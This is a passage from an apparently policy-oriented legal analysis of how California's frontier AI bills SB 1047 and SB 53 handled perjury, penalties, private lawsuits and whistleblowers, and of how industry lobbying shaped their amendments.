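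Settled standards make it easier for a prosecutor to prove that a statement is false, and they let an honest officer know when she is safe. Without them, a prosecutor would find it harder to convict an AI executive, who could nearly always say that experts disagreed. Honest officers would be more anxious, though, and more inclined to have lawyers rewrite their certificates. The lack of standards is therefore a good reason to think the clause would have been hard to use and unpleasant to live under, but it does little to show that honest people would have gone to prison.

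Even with the accounting rules in place, prosecutors can fail to win a conviction. In 2003 they charged Richard Scrushy, the former chief executive of the healthcare company HealthSouth, with false certification and other crimes. Several former HealthSouth finance chiefs pleaded guilty, and some testified against him. The jury acquitted him in 2005. Everyone agreed that HealthSouth's accounts were false, and the dispute was over what he knew.

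The bigger difference is probably what the officers certify. Company accounts mostly describe a period that has ended. They contain estimates, such as how many customers won't pay their bills, but an accountant can base those on years of records. SB 1047 called for an assessment of whether a safety protocol might fail against threats that nobody had yet seen. American securities law also treats forecasts more leniently than accounts. Since 1995, it has shielded many forward-looking statements from private lawsuits if the company labels them as forecasts and warns about what could go wrong.

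Wiener could have drafted a narrower clause that required an officer to swear only to which tests the company had run, what the results were, and whether it had left any out. This would have covered concealed results without requiring an agreed standard for safety or making officers swear to predictions. The drafts of spring and summer 2024 kept statements about testing and predictions in one certificate, and in August Wiener removed the perjury penalty from the whole certificate.

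### Whether a new crime made the bill harder to pass

When California widens a crime, its counties pay for any extra prosecutions and jail places. The constitutional rule on reimbursing local governments makes an exception for laws that create or change a crime. According to the digest in the California Legislature's June 5 print, no reimbursement was required "for a specified reason", which was almost certainly this exception. The state therefore would not have had to reimburse counties for the perjury clause, and the counties' own costs would have been tiny because only a handful of companies would have filed certificates.

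The perjury clause doesn't seem to have slowed the bill in committee either. Both houses have a public safety committee that hears most bills on crime, but the Assembly sent SB 1047 to its privacy, judiciary and appropriations committees instead, with the clause still in it. The appropriations committee would have had to review the bill even without the clause, because the bill set up a new state division and a public computing cluster. The June version also shows that the bill needed only a simple majority.

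Procedure therefore probably had little to do with the clause's removal. In his press release on the August amendments, Wiener gave two reasons: opponents had misrepresented the provision, and a civil penalty was a good enough deterrent against lying to the government. He didn't mention the costs of a new crime. He may have had other reasons, but the ones he gave fit what had happened that summer. Opponents had based their most frightening claim on the clause, and Wiener had spent the first section of his July letter trying to rebut it.

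### What the removal changed

Accounts of what replaced the clause differ. ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle to try and ‘water down’ California's* (2024) reported that no breach of the bill would lead to criminal charges. Crouse wrote that the new statements of compliance would not have the same legal weight. Brookings wrote that California's standard civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government replaced the clause. Calvin referred more vaguely to existing law on false documents.

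Section 115 of the Penal Code already makes it a felony to knowingly offer a false "instrument" for filing in a public office. An officer who sent the attorney general a compliance statement she knew was false might have committed that offence. Her lawyers would have argued that such a statement isn't an "instrument" under section 115, and it isn't clear whether a court would have agreed. So Calvin was right that the amended bill created no new criminal liability, but an officer who lied would still have risked prosecution under existing law.

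The amendment turned what the officer who concealed a bad result had done from a clear crime into an arguable one. It probably made a bigger difference for the officer who bluffed, because section 125 is part of the law of perjury and section 115 requires knowledge that the document is false. The officer who made an honest mistake committed no crime under either version.

Brookings concludes that the change might not have made much difference, because courts rarely convict anyone of perjury. That is reasonable if convictions are the measure. But the article also says that the penalty mostly serves to impress on people that they must tell the truth, and this effect doesn't depend on many prosecutions. A chief technology officer has a stronger personal reason to ask her staff whether they ran the tests if she has to sign under penalty of perjury than if her employer would pay a fine.

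SB 53 treats a false statement as a civil violation by the company, and excuses it only if it was both reasonable and made in good faith. Legislators added that exemption shortly before passing the bill, according to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. An officer who sincerely believed an untested model was safe could have offered that belief as a defence to perjury, but under SB 53 her company could still owe a penalty if the belief was unreasonable.

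## Why the public was given no right to sue

When a developer breaks its own safety framework, for example by skipping a promised test, usually nobody has suffered a loss to sue over. This is the best single explanation for why the frontier AI laws give the public no right to sue, but it is incomplete. California already lets private people sue over some missing warnings without showing that anyone was hurt, and Colorado and New York have recently denied people with obvious losses the right to sue. Businesses had also spent years fighting private lawsuits and could point to two costly examples, and by mid-2025 AI laws normally left enforcement to the attorney general.

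### The case against private suits

In 2025, companies made their usual objections to Senate Bill 243 (SB 243), a California bill on companion chatbots, which people talk to as a friend or partner. The bill required operators to tell users that they were talking to a machine and to have a plan for users who mentioned suicide. It also let injured users sue. TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition. *Companion Chatbots* (2025), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary for a July 15 hearing, quotes their arguments.

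The groups objected that private suits would punish trivial breaches, such as a glitch that stopped one of the reminders the bill then required every three hours. They preferred to have the attorney general as the only enforcer, because companies could then learn from consistent judgments and ask that office for guidance. They also said that private suits are "prone to abuse" and encourage settlements that the public never sees.

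Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is the usual example of what can go wrong when a law lets the public sue. A company needs written consent before it collects someone's fingerprint or face scan. Without it, the person can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, plus legal fees. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court let a mother sue the theme park company Six Flags for taking her 14-year-old son's thumbprint for a season pass, although she didn't claim that anyone had misused it. In 2023, in a case against the burger chain White Castle, the court held that a company breaks the law again with every scan made without consent. White Castle's employees scanned a finger to see their payslips, and the company estimated that it could owe about 9,500 workers more than $17 billion.

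It later settled for $9.4 million. A company can't reasonably risk $17 billion on a trial, even if it expects to win, so plaintiffs' lawyers can get a settlement out of a weak case. The law also stayed uncertain for 15 years after it passed, until Illinois courts decided in 2023 how long people had to sue and whether each scan counted as a separate violation. In August 2024 the state limited each person to one recovery.

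California's Private Attorneys General Act of 2004 lets workers sue over breaches of labour law and collect penalties on the state's behalf. The default penalty is $100 per employee for each pay period. An employer that pays 1,000 people every two weeks and makes the same mistake each time could owe $2.6 million after a year. Until 2024 the state took 75 percent of the penalties and the workers shared the rest. Critics cited a study for a business group which found that workers received about $1,300 each from court cases and about $5,700 each from cases handled by the state labour agency. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways.

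In June 2024 business groups agreed to drop a ballot measure that would have ended these suits. In return, the legislature capped penalties at 15 percent of the usual amount for employers that had already taken reasonable steps to comply, and raised the workers' share to 35 percent. California and Illinois both limited their best-known private enforcement laws that summer, while SB 1047 was in the Assembly. The bill already lacked a private right of action in March, before either law changed.

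The comparison with frontier AI is also imperfect, because both laws affected thousands of small employers, while the frontier laws' penalties apply only to very large companies, which can afford lawyers. But these companies have far more users than White Castle had workers, so a fixed sum per user would quickly add up to an absurd total. A legislature could avoid this by capping the total or limiting damages to actual losses. The Illinois experience is therefore a good argument against awarding a fixed sum to each member of a large class, but a weaker one against private suits in general.

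### The case for private suits

Biometric privacy also provides the best evidence for letting the public sue. Texas has had a law similar to Illinois's since 2009, but only its attorney general can enforce it. Facebook faced cases in both states for scanning the faces in users' photographs. Illinois users sued in 2015 and settled for $650 million, and about 1.6 million of them claimed at least $345 each. The Texas attorney general brought no case under the state's law until February 2022, when he sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, which settled for $1.4 billion in 2024.

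The Texas attorney general recovered more than twice as much as the Illinois plaintiffs, but he sued seven years after they did, when Facebook had already announced that it would shut down its face recognition system. The money went to the state, while in Illinois it went to the people whose faces Facebook had scanned and to their lawyers. The Texas case also weakens TechNet's point about learning from judgments, because attorneys general settle too, and other companies learn little about the law from a settlement.

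Supporters of California's labour law similarly argue that the state can't inspect every workplace, and that private lawyers cost it very little because they take their fees from the winnings. In 2019 the state collected about $88 million as its share of the penalties. Attorneys general also have limited staff for AI cases, so extra enforcers could help.

The attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois, who decide whether to sue, are elected, and holders of the office often run for higher office. A frontier developer may be a large taxpayer, a large employer and a possible donor. An attorney general who lets a breach go doesn't have to explain why, whereas a private plaintiff doesn't need her permission to sue. Ambition can also encourage enforcement, because suing a technology company can be popular. But the argument for private suits holds even if attorneys general aren't generally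 timid, because one of them might be at the wrong moment.

### Why a skipped test is hard to sue over

A plaintiff needs standing, which means a personal stake in the case. In federal court, where many large class actions end up, she must show a concrete harm even if a statute gives her the right to sue. The US Supreme Court applied this rule in 2021 to TransUnion, a credit reporting company that had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The court held that only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to other businesses could claim damages over the reports, because the unsent ones had caused no concrete harm.

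A skipped safety test is arguably even further from a concrete harm, because it isn't about any user in particular. State courts can be more lenient about this requirement, as the Six Flags case shows, but they would still struggle to decide what the missing test was worth to one user. A legislature can set an amount, such as $1,000, but the total could then become enormous, as in White Castle.

Causation is no easier to prove. Suppose a developer skips its biological weapons test and someone later uses the model in an attack. A victim would have to show that the test would have revealed the danger, that the developer would have fixed it, and that the attacker couldn't have got the same help elsewhere. If the developer had instead filed an incident report late, the victim would have to show that an official would have read it if it had arrived on time, and would then have prevented the attack.

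After a catastrophe, the injured can show standing and damages because they have hospital bills and lost wages, but causation is still difficult to prove. So the objection that nobody has been hurt is strongest before a catastrophe, when these laws are supposed to operate.

Legislatures can get around the standing requirement by letting private people enforce the law on the public's behalf. Under Proposition 65, which California's voters passed in 1986, businesses must warn people about chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects. Anyone can sue over a missing warning if she gives 60 days' notice and public prosecutors don't take up the case. She doesn't have to show an injury, and she keeps a quarter of the penalty, which can reach $2,500 a day. A frontier AI law could have let a person who discovered a skipped test bring a case herself if she first asked the attorney general to sue and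 he declined. Federal courts might have refused to hear such cases, but California's courts already hear similar ones under Proposition 65. Legislators in the three states could have chosen this model, so leaving it out was a policy decision that the law of standing didn't force on them.

### The chatbot law that let users sue

If the lack of a victim mattered, legislators should have been more willing to allow private suits where AI hurts identifiable people, and SB 243 does allow them. Its supporters pointed to a 14-year-old boy in Florida who killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot. The Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI online safety bills amid free speech concerns* reports that Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, acknowledged that California's courts were "on the verge of collapse" but said that this harm needed its own remedy.

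The California Legislature's act *Companion chatbots* (2025) lets a person who "suffers injury in fact" from a violation seek an injunction, lawyers' fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary explained that a user could not sue merely because a notice had failed to appear, but could sue if a chatbot failed to refer her to a crisis service and she then had a mental health crisis. They expected such losses to exceed $1,000, so the fixed sum would hardly matter. This may be optimistic, because courts often accept a small financial loss as an injury in fact, and a lawyer could argue that a misled subscriber had suffered one.

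An earlier staff analysis, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)*, describes the same remedies. The Assembly narrowed the bill's duties and removed its outside audits, according to a later analysis from the California Legislature, but it kept the private suits and passed the bill 59 to 1. Governor Newsom signed it on October 13, 2025, two weeks after he signed SB 53. So neither he nor the legislature rejected private suits in AI bills on principle.

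The Assembly's judiciary committee considered both that bill and Wiener's SB 53 on July 15. The next morning, Wiener told the privacy committee that SB 53 was "a transparency Bill, not a liability Bill" and that there was "no new liability for harms", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). SB 53 did not allow private suits, so the Chamber of Commerce's witness asked for milder public enforcement instead. She wanted penalties only for material violations. She also wanted a right to cure, which would let a company fix a breach before it had to pay, but SB 53 does not contain one.

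If Wiener had copied SB 243's clause into SB 53, it would have done little for users while nobody was hurt. After a catastrophe, though, an injured person could have claimed damages and legal fees by proving that a breach of the act caused her injury, without also proving that the developer had been careless. In explaining why he left out liability, Wiener contrasted SB 53 with SB 1047, which had dealt with liability and was vetoed, and told the committee that he hoped for a bill the governor would sign. He didn't cite the difficulty of finding victims. His explanation is plausible for SB 53, but it can't account for SB 1047, which also gave the public no right to sue.

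SB 243 also fits a more political explanation, that legislators find it hard to deny the parents of a dead child the right to sue. Padilla's next chatbot bill would let harmed children sue, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). Nobody had comparable stories about frontier models and mass casualties, so it's impossible to separate the legal explanation from the political one.

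### Victims who cannot sue in New York, Colorado and Texas

New York's consumer law fits less well. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the FAIR Business Practices Act on December 19, 2025, the same day she signed the RAISE Act. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the state's main consumer statute had allowed both public and private enforcement against deceptive practices for nearly 50 years, and the new act extended the statute to "unfair" and "abusive" practices. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Such a practice will nearly always have victims. Attorney General Letitia James listed nursing homes, debt collectors and car dealers among the businesses she had in mind.

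The bill James announced in March 2025 included much broader private rights. According to Inside Class Actions' *New York Passes the FAIR Business Practices Act* (2025), it would have let the public sue over unfair and abusive practices and claim $1,000 on top of actual damages. Legislators dropped both provisions. Hochul then asked for an amendment clarifying that only the attorney general could bring the new claims. Hinshaw's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment to the New York FAIR Business Practices* (2026) records that she signed it on March 27, 2026, the same day she signed the amendment to the RAISE Act.

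Colorado's AI act, signed in May 2024, covers systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. A rejected applicant is easy to identify and may have missed out on a salary, but the act as signed lets only the attorney general enforce it. Texas followed in June 2025 with a law that bans, among other things, AI systems designed to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. Again, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and must give companies 60 days to fix a breach before suing.

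Colorado's law came too late to be a model for SB 1047, but both laws had been enacted by July 2025, when Wiener added the developer duties to SB 53. State privacy laws had set the pattern even earlier. About twenty states have general data privacy laws, and none lets the public sue over every violation. California's comes closest, allowing private suits over certain data breaches. By 2025, a legislator who wanted private suits in an AI bill was asking for an exception to this pattern. In the AI and consumer laws of these two years, a new private right of action seems to have nearly always required an identifiable victim, though having one was far from enough.

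### What employees can sue over

A dismissed employee has lost a salary, which a court can measure, and SB 53 lets her sue. The act's text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A biosecurity researcher who told the attorney general about a skipped test would qualify. If the company retaliated, she could ask for a temporary order before trial, perhaps to get her job back. She would have to show reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken the law. The judge would have to consider whether her treatment might deter her colleagues from speaking up, and the order would stay in force during an appeal.

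Earlier drafts covered many more people. The San Francisco Public Press reports that amendments in early September 2025 removed contractors, board members and most ordinary staff. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, told the paper that if too many people had these protections, more might use them unfairly against the companies. Businesses say much the same about private suits in general.

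The act protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated it, whether or not anyone has been hurt. It also protects her if she reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk before any harm occurs. The paper describes this protection too narrowly when it reports that employees have it only if harm has already happened or if they correctly predict a catastrophe. Wiener told the paper he thought the law applied "before or after" harm, and the text supports him.

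Employees outside the safety teams can still rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which SB 53 preserves. It protects any employee who reports what she reasonably believes to be a breach of the law, so a sales manager who heard about the skipped test could use it. She would have less protection if she reported a danger that broke no law, and a contractor might have none under either SB 53 or section 1102.5. New York's general whistleblower law protects contractors better because it covers many who work for themselves. It also protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety".

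Lawyers disagree about what an employee who wins a whistleblower case in California can recover. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) describes the relief as limited to injunctions and attorneys' fees. SB 53's whistleblower section names only those remedies, but it makes them available in addition to the remedies under all other state laws. A fired researcher could therefore probably also sue for wrongful dismissal and seek lost pay. She might also complain to the state's Labor Commissioner. An analysis from the California Legislature called the commissioner's enforcement costs "unknown but potentially significant".

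### Injured people and misled customers

Someone hurt by a model can still sue its developer for negligence. She must prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused her injury. The developer's published framework could help her, because a jury may treat the precautions in it as evidence of what was reasonable.

California courts presume that a company was negligent if it broke a statute meant to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm she suffered, and the breach caused that harm. Skipping a promised test breaks SB 53, so an injured person could try to use this rule. The developer would reply that the act exists to inform the state and the public, and would quote Wiener on "no new liability for harms". The plaintiff could point to the legislature's finding that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care". It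 isn't clear who would win that argument, and the plaintiff would still have to prove that the breach caused her harm.

The RAISE Act lets a developer argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that California's act has no such clause. This probably makes little practical difference, since defendants can usually make that argument anyway.

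Customers may have a claim if a company's safety statements misled them. The company's safety framework is mostly promises, and a promise sincerely made and later broken isn't necessarily a false statement. The report that a large developer must publish with each new model is more useful to a plaintiff because it has to summarise the developer's risk assessments, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps taken to follow the framework. A hospital that chose a model because the report falsely claimed an outside laboratory had tested it could try to get its money back. The hospital would have a much weaker claim if the report had admitted that there was no test.

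New York's consumer statute lets individuals bring similar claims. Inside Class Actions notes that a private plaintiff must show actual harm, though it need not be financial. Most subscribers would struggle to show that they had read a developer's safety report, let alone that it had harmed them. Business customers have more realistic claims because they check such documents before they buy, but in New York they would probably have to sue under contract or fraud law because the statute protects consumers.

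### Whether California's unfair competition law offers a way in

SB 53 probably doesn't block private suits under California's unfair competition law, though the courts haven't settled the point. That law bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Because it covers "unlawful" practices, a plaintiff can sue under it over a breach of almost any other statute, even one that gives her no right to sue. In 2013, for example, the California Supreme Court let bank customers use the unfair competition law to sue over breaches of a federal law on account disclosures, although Congress had repealed the right to sue under the federal law. A court will refuse such a suit only if another law actually bars it or clearly permits what the company did.

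SB 53's restriction on who can sue applies to the civil penalty, which the state can recover in a case "brought only by the Attorney General". Private plaintiffs can't get penalties under the unfair competition law anyway, but they can get an injunction or the return of their own money. SB 53 also preserves "any rights or remedies under existing law". California's legislators know how to block private suits under other laws. The state's consumer privacy act of 2018 expressly prevents people from using a breach of it as the basis for a private suit under any other law, and SB 53 has no equivalent provision.

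A developer would argue that the legislature meant the attorney general to be the only enforcer, and that a private injunction ordering a company to follow its framework would defeat that purpose. Wiener's remarks to the privacy committee give this argument some support, but courts give little weight to what one legislator said if the text is clear. The text favours the plaintiff fairly strongly, but SB 53 is new and no appellate court appears to have ruled on the question.

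Most users would gain little even if a court agreed with them. Since 2004, a private plaintiff has had to show that she lost money or property because of the violation. A subscriber who would have bought the service anyway has no such loss, so the hospital that relied on a false report is again the most plausible plaintiff.

Public prosecutors, including district attorneys and some city attorneys, can sue under the unfair competition law without showing a loss, for up to $2,500 per violation. They can't seek SB 53's own penalty, but if its exclusivity wording covers only that penalty, they could still sue a developer for failing to follow its framework. If a court counted each misled subscriber as a separate violation, 400 of them could bring the total to $1 million, the maximum under SB 53.

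## Lobbying and the amendments in California

Businesses got several of the enforcement changes they wanted in California. In 2024 nearly all of SB 1047's business opponents attacked its perjury clause, and Senator Wiener removed it. Anthropic had more influence than the others over the bill's civil penalty. Governor Newsom later vetoed the bill, but he didn't give its penalties as a reason. In 2025 opponents of SB 53 got its maximum penalty cut from $10 million to $1 million, which is the clearest case of lobbying weakening a sanction.

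### What opponents asked for in 2024

In April 2024, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber 2024) complained of "excessively harsh penalties". Its examples were the deletion of models and criminal liability, which it attributed to the sworn safety certificates.

Investors joined the lobbying in June. Y Combinator's letter, quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*, argued that the perjury clause would hold AI developers to a standard that applied to no other product. It also objected to the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. In his reply of July 1, Wiener wrote that he was still waiting for detailed proposals from Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, although he had first approached Y Combinator in 2023.

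On August 2, Andreessen Horowitz urged him to "seriously reconsider" the perjury clause. The firm also objected to penalties of 10 and 30 percent and to court-ordered shutdowns, because start-ups that had built products on a model could suddenly lose access to it. That summer, the National Venture Capital Association also sent a letter objecting to "severe penalties, including criminal liability" (NVCA, 2024). *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, predicted that threats of perjury would force developers to leave the state.

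Meta and OpenAI paid less attention to sanctions. In June Meta argued mainly that the bill put too much responsibility on developers and would discourage them from releasing models openly. OpenAI wrote to Wiener on August 21, after he removed the perjury clause. It wanted the federal government to regulate frontier AI and warned that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI hadn't criticised a single provision of the bill.

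Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, asked the legislature to set the whole bill aside. In her letter of August 7, Lofgren (2024) objected that the bill would base developers' liability on tests and guidance that didn't exist yet. She also feared that developers would stop releasing open models if they were liable for what other people did with them. She didn't mention perjury or the size of the penalties. CalChamber (2024) publicised her letter on August 9.

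### What Anthropic wanted

Anthropic asked Wiener to remove the perjury clause, but it cared much more about limiting civil enforcement. Press accounts can give the impression that it asked only for limits on civil enforcement. The Los Angeles Times (2024), for example, reported that the company wanted the bill to hold developers responsible for causing catastrophes instead of relying on "pre-harm enforcement", and didn't mention perjury.

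Anthropic (2024) set out its proposals in a July 23 letter to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. In a list of "minor changes", the company proposed removing "mentions of criminal penalties or legal terms like 'perjury'" (p. 6), saying only that these weren't essential to the bill's main aims.

By pre-harm enforcement, Anthropic meant cases in which the state sued a developer although nobody had been hurt, for instance because the developer's tests fell short of an official standard. The company wanted to allow such cases only if a developer:

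- failed to write, publish or implement a safety protocol;
- made materially false statements about its protocol;
- created an imminent risk of catastrophe.

The developer would have decided what went into the protocol, but after a catastrophe a court would have considered the protocol's quality in deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. If a poor protocol had contributed to the catastrophe, the developer would have shared liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

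Anthropic had a good reason for not wanting the state to prescribe safety tests. Its leaders had spent months writing the company's own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. A new state agency with no experience of building these models could easily have required the wrong tests, then helped the attorney general penalise companies for not running them. Anthropic also stood to benefit, since it would have found it easy to comply with a law based on policies like its own.

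The company proposed relying on developers' fear of liability instead. It argued that developers who doubted the risk of catastrophe could choose not to guard against it, "at their own peril". But a catastrophe would mostly harm other people. A developer that thought one very unlikely might spend little on preventing it, and if the developer was wrong, it might not have enough money to pay for the damage.

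### Which requests succeeded

The appropriations committee passed the bill on August 15, with amendments that Wiener said took account of Anthropic's concerns. The table shows what happened to the main enforcement requests.

| Request or objection | Who made it | Result in August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the perjury clause | CalChamber and Y Combinator objected to it; Anthropic asked for its removal; Andreessen Horowitz asked Wiener to reconsider it | Granted |
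| Limit civil enforcement before any harm | Anthropic | Granted in part: narrower than requested for the main penalty, but broader for injunctions |
| Stop courts ordering a model's deletion | CalChamber and Andreessen Horowitz objected to deletion; Anthropic wanted a few copies kept in secure storage instead | Granted in part: the bill no longer named deletion, but courts could order "other relief" |
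| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Anthropic | Granted in part: another agency took over some of its powers |
| Make the protocol's quality a factor in judging reasonable care | Anthropic | Granted |
| Reduce the penalties | CalChamber, Andreessen Horowitz and NVCA objected to their severity | The 10 and 30 percent limits stayed |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections and leave out contractors | Anthropic | Refused |
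| Allow 15 days, not 72 hours, to report an incident | Anthropic | Refused |
| Set the bill aside | Lofgren | Refused |

Wiener limited the main penalty more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic's proposal would have let the attorney general act against a developer that ignored its protocol or lied about it, even if nobody had been hurt. The final text allowed the penalty only if there was harm or an imminent risk. The attorney general could still ask for an injunction over any violation, which Anthropic (2024) called "a vector for overreach" in its August 21 letter to Newsom.

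Wiener may have narrowed the penalty as much as he did because he had already been describing the bill that way. In his July 1 letter to the investors, he wrote that the attorney general could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. This wasn't true of the bill at the time. In June, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) had described a civil penalty with no such condition, and Anthropic read the July text the same way. The August amendment brought the penalty closer to his description, although it still covered harms much smaller than a catastrophe.

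None of these letters asked Wiener to base the penalties on the cost of computing power instead of the cost of development. Andreessen Horowitz was already quoting the new basis on August 2, so Wiener must have changed it before the August amendments.

At least one objection backfired. After CalChamber complained of a catch-22 in the bill's safety exemption, the Assembly's privacy committee removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have to meet the full safety duties. The committee also made outside audits mandatory.

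The August amendments didn't win over many opponents. Anthropic told Newsom that the bill was now "halfway" between the original and Anthropic's own version, and that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company wasn't certain. In a letter to the Speaker of the Assembly on August 19, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), both California Democrats in Congress, praised the "great improvements", particularly the new public reporting requirements, but still wanted the legislature to reject the bill. OpenAI came out against it two days later. According to Fortune (2024), Wiener said he hadn't conceded everything the industry wanted.

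### The veto

Newsom gave three main reasons for vetoing SB 1047, in a message largely reprinted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He thought the rules should take into account how people used a model, whereas the bill applied the same strict standards whether a system made critical decisions or performed basic tasks. He also wanted regulation to be based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

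Newsom didn't object to the penalties, the injunctions or the attorney general's role. He wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable", which could be an argument for stronger enforcement.

At a technology conference twelve days before the veto, Newsom said he was worried about the bill's "chilling effect", particularly on open-source developers. Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and Lofgren had all made that argument, which was partly about liability. The companies may well have influenced the veto, but if so, they probably persuaded him that the whole bill would discourage open development, not that particular fines were too high.

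Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 focused on large models is also hard to reconcile with SB 53, which he signed a year later. SB 53 has the same computing threshold, and most of its duties apply only to large companies. If he had mainly wanted to regulate small but dangerous models, he would have had good reason to veto SB 53 too.

### From preventing harm to disclosing risks

After the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, to lead a working group on frontier AI that would help shape the next bill. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, and CalChamber had quoted her calling it "overly and arbitrarily restrictive". Andreessen Horowitz had also invested in her start-up, World Labs. None of this discredits the group's report, which made some recommendations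 that businesses disliked.

The group's final report, published in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose how they assess and reduce risks, and that they report dangerous incidents to the government. It also supported outside evaluation and better protection for whistleblowers. The group compared AI developers to tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. Policymakers could have acted sooner if the tobacco companies had been forced to disclose it.

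Wiener used the report when he added the developer duties to SB 53 that summer. He left out SB 1047's duty to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of causing one. SB 53 instead requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and tell the truth about them.

SB 53 is close to what Anthropic had proposed in July 2024, but it leaves out the liability for catastrophes that the company had wanted to combine with disclosure. In its letter to Newsom that August, Anthropic warned that under transparency rules alone, companies could adopt very weak safety practices "while facing only the very soft incentive of public disapproval". SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its framework but not for writing a weak one that meets the law's requirements. Anthropic endorsed the bill anyway, praising Wiener for relying on disclosure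 instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047.

The new approach made heavy penalties harder to defend. Under SB 1047, a developer might have faced a penalty for releasing a model that later caused thousands of deaths, and a $100 million fine doesn't seem excessive for that. Under SB 53, the breach might be a late report or a missing section in a framework, so CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, another trade group, could complain about a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error".

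A better argument for modest penalties is that each company chooses what to promise in its framework. Suppose a company is considering a promise to have an outside laboratory test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons. If breaking that promise could cost $100 million, the company's lawyers will probably tell it to promise only "appropriate testing". Heavy fines could therefore make companies more likely to follow their frameworks, but also make those frameworks less useful.

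This argument doesn't apply to lying, though. Disclosure rules work only if companies tell the truth, and the tobacco companies did the most harm by concealing what they knew. A developer could easily make more than $1 million by hiding a bad test result until after a launch. SB 53 applies the same maximum penalty to late paperwork and deliberate concealment, but a disclosure law could reasonably set a low maximum for the first and a much higher one for the second.

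### The changes of September 2025

The last major amendments to SB 53 were published on September 5, 2025, about a week before the legislature passed the bill. Staff of the Assembly's privacy committee wrote that the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns" and listed the lower maximum penalty and the good-faith exemption for false statements among the changes. They called the result "much more lenient" than SB 1047's enforcement provisions.

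The staff analysis doesn't identify who proposed the $1 million figure. The three trade groups wanted lighter penalties, but they were still unhappy after the cut. They repeated CalChamber's July requests for a right to cure of at least 60 days and for penalties only in cases of material non-compliance. SB 53 includes neither. They also wanted more flexibility in the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. SB 53 keeps the deadline but lets a developer amend its report if it learns more later.

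They may have remained opposed partly because the amendments didn't lower the penalty for every violation. An earlier version of SB 53 had several tiers of penalties, with larger amounts for worse violations. The final version sets a single maximum of $1 million and makes the amount depend on severity. If the lower tiers were below $1 million, which seems likely, the maximum penalty for a minor violation went up.

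Two other amendments may have weakened enforcement more than the lower maximum did. Wiener dropped the outside audits, which would have started in 2030, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Auditors might have told the attorney general that a developer had skipped a test it promised to run. A contractor hired to run the test would also know it was skipped, but the act wouldn't protect her if she reported it. Anthropic had asked for contractors to lose this protection under SB 1047 and for a 15-day reporting deadline, and it got both a year later.

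The working group's recommendations don't easily explain these changes. The group had recommended independent evaluation and cautioned against using developers' size to decide which ones to regulate, but Wiener removed the audits and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. The trade groups quoted the warning about size and asked him to focus on the risk of each model instead. He refused, so they didn't get everything they wanted.

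OpenAI sought a different concession, urging Newsom in August 2025 to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed up to federal safety testing or to the European Union's code of practice for AI. SB 53 grants a small part of this request. It allows the Office of Emergency Services to let developers meet the incident reporting rules by following federal ones that are at least as strict, but the European code doesn't count.

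### What the companies spent

Official filings don't show how much anyone spent lobbying on SB 1047 or SB 53. Organisations that employ lobbyists in California report their total lobbying spending to the state every quarter and list the bills they lobbied on, but they don't have to divide the total between bills. Meta's quarterly total, for example, could include work on privacy, children's safety and taxes as well as AI.

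Spending would also be a poor guide to influence. Anthropic probably affected the text of SB 1047 more than any other company, largely through a seven-page letter of specific proposals. Y Combinator's letter cost very little and helped make the perjury clause notorious.

Campaign spending is reported separately from lobbying. In late August 2025, shortly before the final amendments to SB 53, Meta announced a political committee that would spend tens of millions of dollars supporting state candidates who favoured lighter AI regulation. Legislators must have known about this, but there is no public evidence that it changed the bill.

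### How far lobbying explains the result

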